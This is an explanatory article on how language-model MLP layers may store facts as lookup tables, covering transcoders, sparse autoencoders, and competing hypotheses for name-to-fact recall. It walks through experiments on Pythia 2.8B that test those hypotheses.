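# Memorized lookup tables in MLP layers and the limits of sparse feature decomposition

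## What are MLP layers, sparse features and transcoders?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text will continue, and in doing so it also learns facts. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model continues with "basketball". The name itself doesn't indicate the sport, so the answer must come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs, call this factual recall. Considerable evidence suggests that the facts are stored in one kind of component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. One of the main tools for studying MLP layers is the transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using units that a person can hope to interpret individually. It is unclear whether transcoders are suited to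 explaining factual recall, because some of the storage may work like a lookup table that maps a name to a sport through intermediate steps with no meaning that anyone could state.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Michael Jordan" usually makes two. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so it can bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP layer then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in a form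 that comes down to this:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus all the outputs so far. (The Pythia models, a family that interpretability researchers often study, compute the two parts side by side instead of one after the other. The addition works the same way.)

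An MLP layer is a small network in its own right: a linear map, a simple nonlinear function f, and a second linear map. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as f(x·Kᵀ)·V, leaving out constant terms. The same formula is easier to follow one neuron at a time:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + f(x·k₃) v₃ + …

Neuron i has an input direction kᵢ and an output direction vᵢ. The product x·kᵢ measures how strongly the residual stream points along kᵢ. Applying f to this product gives the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds vᵢ multiplied by its activation to the output. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has 1,024 dimensions in its residual stream and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 MLP layers, or 65,536 neurons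 in all. With proportions like these, MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to try to explain an MLP layer is to collect the texts that activate each neuron and use them to label it. This sometimes works, but it often fails because a neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

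The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes some interference, because when one feature is active, others that share its dimensions appear faintly active too. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

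Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

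Facts about people seem well suited to this kind of packing, because there are many people and very little text is about any one of them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features in general as natural candidates for superposition. When features outnumber neurons, there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons must serve more than one.

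### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model has squeezed many features into few dimensions, a wider network might spread them out again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at this. It takes an activation vector x from the model, converts it into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from the few that remain:

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each unit of the SAE is called a latent and has an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on an MLP layer of 512 neurons, the largest with 131,072 latents. Latents are part of the SAE and need not match the features of the model it was trained to explain.

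A transcoder has the same anatomy and a different target. It receives the *input* of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's *output*. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, with simpler letters:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Row i of the matrix E is the encoder direction of latent i, which is the pattern the latent detects in the input. Column i of D is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the output when active. The constant vectors b and c are also learned. The first term of the loss measures how far the transcoder's output is from the original MLP layer's output. The second term sums the activations, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active latents. Apart from the constants, the transcoder has the same formula as the MLP layer, but it is much wider and most of its latents are inactive at any one time.

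Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) later dropped the sparsity penalty in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* and kept only the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations on each token. They also added a "skip" connection, a single matrix that maps input directly to output, so that the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the layer's behavior.

The change of target matters because an SAE describes only what the model represents at one place. Put one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and the result is two lists of latents with thousands of neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a latent for Polish surnames, before the layer, causes some other latent to fire after it. Would an English surname have done the same? Does a Polish surname always do it? One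 prompt can't settle this, since the strength of the link depends on the state of the neurons on that input. A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. If latent i sits in an earlier layer and latent j in a later one, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of i and eⱼ the encoder direction of j. Only zᵢ varies with the prompt. The product dᵢ·eⱼ is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights, and it holds for every input. In this sense a transcoder models a computation. It models the *layer's* computation only if it gets to the output in the way the layer does, and the loss above checks nothing except the output.

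Transcoder latents seem at least as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write and grade the descriptions, and found a larger advantage for transcoders. It is less clear how much either tool improves on plain neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the gain from SAEs is small ("key-value memories" is another name for the neurons of an MLP layer). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

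### From one layer to a whole model

A transcoder's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares designs with L0 between 289 and 452. The error term, MLP(x) − TC(x), is the part of the MLP layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates a single MLP layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers all the layers at once. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For example, the reconstructed output at layer 5 is the sum of what latents from layers 1 to 5 write there. The group trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google has also publicly released SAEs and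 transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, alongside the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025).

Swapping all of a model's MLP layers for transcoders gives a replacement model. Small errors in one layer feed into the next, so the replacement model can drift from the original even when each transcoder looks accurate. On test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, the best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the error terms back in and freeze the attention patterns and a rescaling step called normalization at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but they point out that this is true by construction and does not show that the two networks use the same mechanism.

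From this corrected version they draw an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt of how tokens, active latents and error terms contribute to the output. The number on each arrow is the size of one node's direct linear effect on another. Arrows lead out of error terms but never into them, so the graph doesn't explain where an error term came from, even though it influences the output.

### Facts, lookup tables and hashing

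Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). In factual recall, the prompt supplies the first two and the model must produce the third from its weights. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

A lookup table is a mapping, such as a telephone directory, that lists an output for each input separately, with no rule connecting the entries. Addition doesn't qualify, even if someone prints the sums as a table, because a short rule generates them all. The term applies regardless of how a machine finds the right entry.

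A program can look up a stored fact using a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns an input into a code, usually a short number, and gives similar inputs unrelated codes. "Michael Jordan" might become 4417 and "Michael Gordon" 0962. The facts about each man are stored in a hash table, not in the function itself. The table uses the function to decide where each entry goes. To find Jordan's sport, a program hashes his name, goes to slot 4417 and reads "basketball" there. Two names occasionally get the same code, so the table needs a way to tell them apart. The difference between the function and the table matters for neural networks because one part of a model could turn names into codes while another part stores the answers.

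### Why researchers look for facts in MLP layers

The idea that MLP layers work as a memory comes largely from the neuron-by-neuron formula above. Geva and colleagues called each kᵢ a key and each vᵢ a value. They sampled 160 keys from their 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Passages for lower-layer keys often shared a last word, while those for upper-layer keys often shared a topic, such as television shows. Other measurements in the study count against treating a layer as a simple table with one neuron per row. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron.

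Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer and kept those that mattered across many wordings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted a cutoff until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Most of the probability remained without them, which suggests that much of what produces the answer lies elsewhere.

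*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a different test on GPT-2 XL, a model that writes text from left to right. The experiment ran the model on 1,000 factual prompts, garbled the subject's name with random noise, and then restored the model's internal states a few at a time to see which of them brought the right answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the name ("Jordan" in the running example), restoring the output of middle MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The paper also introduces ROME, a method for rewriting facts that treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a memory in which a key is a whole pattern of activity across the neurons. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the pattern for a chosen subject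 retrieves a new value. After such an edit, the model can generate text that places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

A follow-up method called MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time.

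Successfully editing a fact at a layer is limited evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly and compared where the restoration test locates each one with where ROME edits work best. The two were essentially unrelated. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the test's results raised this to 94.8%. An edit can evidently override a fact at a layer where the test did not locate it. This result considerably weakens the case that each fact has a precise location, but not the case that MLP layers take part in recall.

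None of this work explains how the model gets from the name to the sport. Using a transcoder to explain this assumes that, on any one input, the layer's computation splits into a few steps that a person can describe. That assumption is reasonable for a computation that follows rules, but less so for a table of unrelated entries. Michael Jordan's entry has no bearing on the next athlete's, and there may be no readable steps between the tokens of his name and the word "basketball".

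## How could an MLP layer turn a name into a fact?

To recall Michael Jordan's sport, a model has to use both of his names, since plenty of other people share one or the other. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined how attention brings the two together in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. For names of two tokens, the team found that what reaches the next MLP layers is roughly a sum of two vectors, plus a constant that makes no difference here:

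x(Michael Jordan) = first(Michael) + last(Jordan)

Both "first" and "last" are fixed lists with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The surname's vector is its starting vector plus the output of the model's first MLP layer, which in Pythia depends only on the token. The first name's vector is what attention in the first two layers carries forward. The two lists use different parts of the residual stream, so "Duncan" has different vectors as a first name and as a surname. The sum of the two vectors encodes that the first name is Michael and that the surname is Jordan, but it holds no information about the combination. For most athletes, that isn't enough to read off a sport directly.

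### The four-name problem

Suppose that a neuron should fire on two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and stay silent on the swapped names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, written here as w(name). Since x is a sum of two vectors, this reading is a sum of two numbers, one for each token. The two real athletes together use each of the four tokens once, and so do the two swapped names. For every possible choice of w, therefore,

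w(Michael Jordan) + w(Tim Duncan) = w(Michael Duncan) + w(Tim Jordan)

Suppose the neuron fires when its reading exceeds some threshold t. If it fires on both real athletes, the left side is greater than 2t, and so is the right side. Two numbers that add up to more than 2t can't both be t or less, so the neuron must fire on at least one of the swapped names.

Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1, and its weights add 0.8 for Michael, 0.4 for Tim, 0.5 for Jordan and 0.7 for Duncan. Michael Jordan totals 1.3 and Tim Duncan 1.1, so the neuron fires for both. It doesn't fire for Tim Jordan, who totals 0.9, but it does for Michael Duncan, whose 1.5 is higher than either real player's total. Lowering Duncan's weight to 0.1 reduces Michael Duncan to 0.9, but it also reduces Tim Duncan to 0.5. Raising Tim's weight to 1.0 then brings Tim Duncan back to 1.1, but it increases Tim Jordan to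 1.5. Changing the threshold doesn't help either. The two swapped names always have the same combined total as the two real names, so the higher swapped total can never be below the lower real one.

The shortage gets worse as the table grows. With 100 first names and 100 surnames, a linear reading has 200 adjustable numbers but must get 10,000 combinations right.

The equation holds only for linear readings. After the neurons apply their nonlinear function, the outputs for the four names no longer have to satisfy the equation, and an MLP layer can use this in several ways.

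### One neuron per person

The most direct solution gives each person a neuron that works as an AND gate:

ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

Here is_michael is a reading that equals 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and is_jordan does the same for the surname. On "Michael Jordan" the neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. On "Michael Duncan" it outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and on "Tim Duncan" the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A second neuron does the same for Tim Duncan. The four-name problem doesn't arise, because no neuron has to fire on both players. (Pythia uses a smoothed relative of the ReLU called the GELU, which can do nearly the same job.)

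Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealized layer of this kind. The first matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, the activation function suppresses spurious matches, and the second matrix writes everything the model has stored about Michael Jordan, including his sport and his team. In the previous section's notation, the neuron's output direction vᵢ encodes all these facts.

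This scheme is easy to understand but uses neurons inefficiently. Each person needs a separate neuron, which is inactive on nearly all text.

### Many neurons per person

Neurons go further if people share them. A neuron with the formula

ReLU(is_michael + is_tim + is_jordan + is_duncan − 1)

fires on (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan). That covers both players and, as the proof requires, the swapped names too: all four get exactly 1. The neuron also has to write the facts about both men at once, so by itself it can't tell Jordan's team from Duncan's. The remedy is to give each person several neurons, each shared with different people.

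Suppose Michael Jordan has three neurons, one shared with Tim Duncan, one with George Brett and one with LeBron James. Each neuron adds one unit of evidence for each of its two players' cities. The name "Michael Jordan" activates all three neurons, so Chicago gets three units, while San Antonio, Kansas City and Los Angeles get one each. "Michael Duncan" activates only the neuron shared with Tim Duncan, so Chicago and San Antonio tie at one unit. Chicago gets the most evidence for "Michael Jordan" because all of his neurons add to it, while the other cities get less because he shares each neuron with a different player.

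Google DeepMind's team calls this hypothesis single-step detokenization. Detokenization means converting several tokens into a representation of the one thing they stand for. "Single-step" adds the claim that each neuron reads directly from the name tokens and writes facts directly, with no intermediate step. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces detokenization for ordinary words in twelve models and finds that attention writes a signal from the earlier pieces of a word, which the MLP layer combines with the vector of the last piece. The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it leaves open whether names like Michael Jordan work the same way.

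*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that sharing neurons can work at scale. It considers a layer that receives m yes-or-no inputs, only a few of them on at once, and has to make the AND of every pair available. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons that connect to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. All of these neurons fire when the pair is on, while other inputs accidentally set off only a few of them at a time, so those responses have little effect on the average.

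For a fixed error, the number of neurons this requires grows only as the eighth power of log m. That is eventually far slower than m², but at 1,000 inputs the eighth power of the natural logarithm is about 5 million, while m² is only 1 million. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only for much larger sets of inputs, although fewer neurons than it specifies might be enough.

A trained network can settle on something less tidy. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the same all-pairs task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output. A neuron's weight for each input took one of two values, around 0.1 or −0.25, with no apparent pattern. If two of the inputs stand for Michael and Jordan, the neurons fall into four groups, and with a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their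 outputs are:

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Michael 0.1, Jordan −0.25 | Michael −0.25, Jordan 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jordan only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Michael only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND, although none of the four groups computes it. The network learned this kind of solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, so readable AND neurons evidently don't appear just because there is room for them. The task differs from remembering people, though, because it requires every pair, while a model needs only the pairs that name someone.

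Sharing can also follow the fact instead of the person. If a network has to store only whether each name belongs to a basketball player, a neuron can cover any block of names that happen to have the same answer. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) constructs a small example with three possible first tokens (the rows) and three possible second tokens (the columns):

| Table to store | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
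|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |

The outputs of the two neurons add up to the stored table. Six of the table's entries equal 1, so using one AND neuron per entry would have taken six neurons. Neuron 1 fires when each of the two tokens is either number one or number three. Those tokens have nothing in common except that their entries form a block that one neuron can cover. The blocks are messier in the trained versions because neurons can take fractional values and subtract from one another.

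### Hash first, look up later

In the third mechanism, which Google DeepMind's team calls hash and lookup, early MLP layers transform the input before any neuron detects basketball players. These layers act as a hash function, giving each name a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for every other name, including names that share a token with it. Later layers then read attributes from these vectors.

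The simplest way to build a basketball neuron is to add up the vectors of all the basketball players and use the total as the neuron's input weights. Without hashing, this fails badly on the four names. Suppose that the vectors for Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The weights for Jordan and Duncan together then contain all four tokens once, and each name's reading just counts how many of its tokens appear there:

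| Name | Reading from summed tokens | Reading from hashed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 2 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, each full name has its own code, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other three. The neuron's weights are code(Michael Jordan) + code(Tim Duncan), so the real names now total 2 and the swapped ones total 0. The proof no longer applies because it relied on splitting every vector into a first-name part and a surname part, which these codes don't have.

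Hashing removes this obstacle, but the number of names is still limited. The residual stream of Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, and two random codes of length 1 in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. If a single neuron summed the codes of 500 players, the overlaps would add up to noise of about 0.44, against a signal of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron would fire for roughly one in eight unrelated names. A model that worked this way would need several neurons, or codes that overlap less than random ones.

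The hashing step requires very little learning. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, provided that few inputs are on at once. In some neurons the random weights for Michael and Jordan have the same sign, so the two inputs reinforce each other, and in the rest they partly cancel. Adding the outputs of the first group and subtracting those of the second gives a reading that averages zero unless both names are present. Newgas also found that when ten or more inputs were on at once during training, some networks left the first layer at its random starting weights and relied entirely on the readout. All the knowledge about athletes would then be in the lookup step, as it is in the hash table of an ordinary program.

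A single MLP layer could in principle do both steps, with the code in its neuron activations and the answers in its second matrix. This is roughly the assumption behind ROME, a method for editing facts. Google DeepMind's hypothesis is that the two steps happen in different layers, which makes it easier to distinguish from the alternatives.

### What each mechanism predicts

| | One neuron per person | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
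|---|---|---|---|
| Do later MLP layers build on earlier ones? | No | No | Yes, lookup layers need the codes |
| Do different facts about one person use the same neurons? | Yes, one neuron | Yes, the same group | Only for hashing; lookup neurons can differ |
| What happens with an unknown name? | No person's neuron fires | A few neurons may fire, with conflicting outputs | The hashing layers treat it like any other name |
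| Where does the sport become readable? | At the layer that holds the person's neuron | Gradually, if the person's neurons span several layers | Abruptly, where lookup begins |

The second row separates the hypotheses most clearly. Under single-step detokenization, a neuron that recognizes Michael Jordan should help supply both his sport and his team, so the neurons that matter for one fact should matter equally for the others. Under hash and lookup, one neuron could respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to the codes of everyone on a Chicago team.

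The last row depends on what counts as readable. Researchers usually fit a linear reading, called a probe, on some names and test it on others. The test names have to be new because nearly perpendicular codes are so easy to tell apart that a probe could memorize the sport of every name it was fitted on. A pure hash code doesn't help the probe on new names, so the probe should do no better after the hashing layers than it did on the original tokens, and then improve sharply.

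Google DeepMind's team deliberately stated both hypotheses in strong forms and didn't expect either to be exactly true. Training would probably adjust even a perfect hashing layer so that known names stood out, and some information about sports would then leak into the codes. This weaker version of hash and lookup is more plausible but much harder to refute, since it is compatible with a gradual rise in readability. The team also mentions a hypothesis in which each neuron is a weak, independent classifier for the sport, and the layer adds up their outputs without ever identifying the person.

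An interpretability researcher would also find different things under each mechanism. Google DeepMind's team calls a property of a single example, such as being Michael Jordan, a microfeature, and a property that many examples share, such as having the first name George, a macrofeature. With one neuron per person, each neuron is a microfeature, and a researcher could label it by looking at the text that activates it. With single-step detokenization, neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of people, so "is Michael Jordan" would exist only as a pattern across the neurons that respond to him. A researcher would need a tool that represents the whole pattern as a single unit.

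Hash and lookup also gives Michael Jordan his own direction, but it does the same for Tim Jordan, so finding the direction wouldn't show that the model has stored any facts about the person. The lookup neurons might be interpretable, but a neuron that represents "plays basketball" already expresses the answer. None of the three mechanisms needs a macrofeature between the name and the sport, such as a type of athlete, that would explain why this name leads to basketball.

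## What did researchers find when they took a fact lookup apart?

The Google DeepMind team that proposed the single-step detokenization and hash and lookup hypotheses also tested both on a real language model. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to a sport. They report that they mostly failed, but they showed that neither hypothesis holds in its strong form. They also identified which layers do the lookup, a finding that later studies of other models support.

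### Narrowing the lookup to five layers

Google DeepMind's team picked Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could recall which sport many athletes play. They started with several thousand people in Wikidata who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt opened with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" to get the model to answer with a sport without biasing it towards any of the three.

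Keeping only correct answers could still include some lucky guesses. If the model had learned nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, it would be right about 333 times, and those answers would look like stored facts. The 50% threshold makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The team then looked for the place where the sport first appears. Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between positions separately. The team ran the model on one athlete, swapped in the output that a single head or MLP layer had produced for an athlete in a different sport, and measured how much the answer changed. Only a few components had a large direct effect, and the important heads mostly read from the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 of layer 16. Combining its weights with the weights that turn the final vector into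 words gives three fixed directions, one per sport. For 98% of the athletes, the direction that best matches the vector at the last token of the name is the one for the correct sport, so the lookup must be finished by layer 16.

The same three directions work much earlier. Accuracy reaches about 90% by layer 6 and levels off around layer 8. (Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, and the numbering starts at 0.) The team could therefore discard most of the model and check what each cut cost:

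| What remains of the model | Athletes with the right sport |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of the filter |
| Three fixed directions in place of layer 16 onward | 98% |
| Also no text before the name, and no attention from layer 2 onward | Up to 94% |
| Also no layers after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also a constant in place of layer 1's MLP output | 81% |

Removing the earlier text has little effect on the lookup, so the model retrieves the sport whenever it processes the name, whether or not a request for the sport comes first. Attention matters only in layers 0 and 1, where it brings in the first name, and disabling it in either layer ruins the lookup.

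Five MLP layers remain, 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in all, working at a single token position. For two-token names, the input is the sum of two vectors described in the previous section, and the layers get the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The researchers stopped at layer 6 partly for convenience. Accuracy rises fairly steadily with each added layer, and they say almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have worked. They believe the layers after 6 mostly strengthen the representation of a sport the model has already retrieved.

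### Testing single-step detokenization

If each neuron reads the name and writes facts directly, none of the five layers depends on the others. Google DeepMind's team tested this by cutting the connections between layers, one pair at a time. For example, to cut the link from layer 2 to layer 4, they replaced layer 2's output with its average in the input to layer 4. Performance fell noticeably, especially when the link started at layer 2, which suggests that later layers use something layer 2 computes.

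However, cutting the link could disrupt the neurons in layer 3 even if layer 2 does nothing to identify the person. Layer 2 might apply the same change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and training would then have fitted the neurons in layer 3 to doubled surnames.

Single-step detokenization also predicts that the neurons that help the model recall Michael Jordan's sport matter about equally for every other fact about him. The team found nine facts that the model could complete: his sport, his league, his team, his shirt number, the state where he went to college, his draft year (1984), the year he played at the Olympics (1992), his role in *Space Jam* and his majority ownership of the Charlotte Hornets. At the token "Jordan", they set each neuron in turn to its average over all 1,500 athletes and recorded how the log probability of each answer changed. This gave each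 fact a list of about 50,000 effects. If the prediction is right, the lists for any two facts should be similar.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between 1984 and 1992. The team had no good explanation for that one except that both are years.

Shared neurons would produce some mismatch even if the hypothesis were true. A neuron that Michael Jordan shares with Tim Duncan supports "basketball" for both men, but it also supports both Chicago and San Antonio, so removing it affects the two kinds of fact differently. That could weaken the correlations but seems unlikely to remove them. The test covers only one athlete, though, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing. At the very least, if some neurons do recognize Michael Jordan, each supplies only some of his facts.

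The hypothesis also says where the model combines the two names: in the same neurons that send the sport onward. A neuron that acts as an AND gate for Michael Jordan should respond to the full name more strongly than its responses to the two parts would suggest. The team measured this with the non-linear excess:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (everyone else)

Each term is the neuron's average value on those names. The excess is 0 for a neuron that adds its responses to the two tokens. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an AND gate, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for an OR gate, which fires on either token.

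A positive excess doesn't show that the neuron did the combining itself, because an earlier neuron may have done so and passed the result on. The team therefore compared the excess before and after the neuron's nonlinear function. For the AND gate in the previous section, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), the comparison looks like this:

| | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Everyone else | Excess |
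|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The excess appears only at the ReLU, so this neuron computes the AND. A neuron that relays an AND from an earlier layer has an excess of 1 both before and after the ReLU.

For each athlete, the team averaged over about 100 first names and 100 surnames, took the increase in each neuron's excess, and weighted it by how strongly the neuron's output acts on head 20 of layer 16. The sum is the name-specific signal that neurons both compute and send directly to the head. Under single-step detokenization, this sum should account for nearly all of the excess that reaches the head, but the median share was about 23%. Much of the signal evidently comes from neurons that received an already combined name from an earlier layer.

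The team is wary of this measurement because it takes a difference of differences of differences and depends on several debatable choices, such as leaving out neurons whose excess falls. They report that other choices gave similar results, and that the share stayed far below 100% even after allowing for the slightly negative outputs of Pythia's GELU. Defending single-step detokenization would therefore require a separate explanation for each of the three results, and the low correlations alone are hard to reconcile with it.

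### Testing hash and lookup

None of this is evidence against the hash and lookup hypothesis. Its strong form predicts that the early layers treat all names alike and that the sport suddenly becomes readable.

The team tested when the sport becomes readable by fitting linear probes on 80% of the names and testing them on the other 20%, with ten random splits per layer. The probe on the summed name tokens was already right about half the time, compared with a third by chance, probably because some name tokens belong to only one athlete. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, whereas pure hashing would have left it flat at first. It rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 does more of the lookup than the layers before it.

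The size of the MLP outputs also counts against pure hashing. The team combined every single-token first name in its data with every single-token surname, then compared the names of known athletes with the rest. The athletes' names produced larger outputs as early as layers 1 and 2. This evidence is weaker, because a hashing mechanism could have a more efficient routine for common names. The difference at layer 1 is also odd, since holding that layer's output constant has little effect on which sport the model gives. The team thinks layer 1 helps later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete.

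One result favors hashing. A linear layer would satisfy the equation behind the four-name problem:

MLP(Michael Jordan) + MLP(Tim Duncan) = MLP(Michael Duncan) + MLP(Tim Jordan)

The team measured the distance between the two sides and divided it by the distance they got after replacing the swapped names with two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer treats a name as the sum of its parts. A ratio of 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the real players than arbitrary unknown names are. Most layers had a ratio of 0.6 to 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. When the team randomly shuffled the weights, the ratio was only 0.2 to 0.4, so training has made the layers separate a name from its parts more than an arbitrary nonlinear layer would. Starting from unknown names instead of real players made no significant difference, as hashing predicts.

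The residual stream changes less than the MLP outputs do, because each layer only adds to what is already there. The residual stream's ratio was about 30% after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6. Breaking up names also may not be the layers' purpose, since any mechanism that looks up full names has to respond to more than their separate parts.

The team's best guess is the weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the hashing layers also add some information about the sport. Almost any gradual improvement would fit this version, so it describes the results more than it explains them.

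### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation involved many neurons with no obvious meaning, but one neuron was partly readable. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active on the name of a random baseball player than on that of a random other athlete 89.3% of the time (this is its AUC, and guessing would give 50%). The neuron also affects the answer. Setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of "baseball" from about 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57%.

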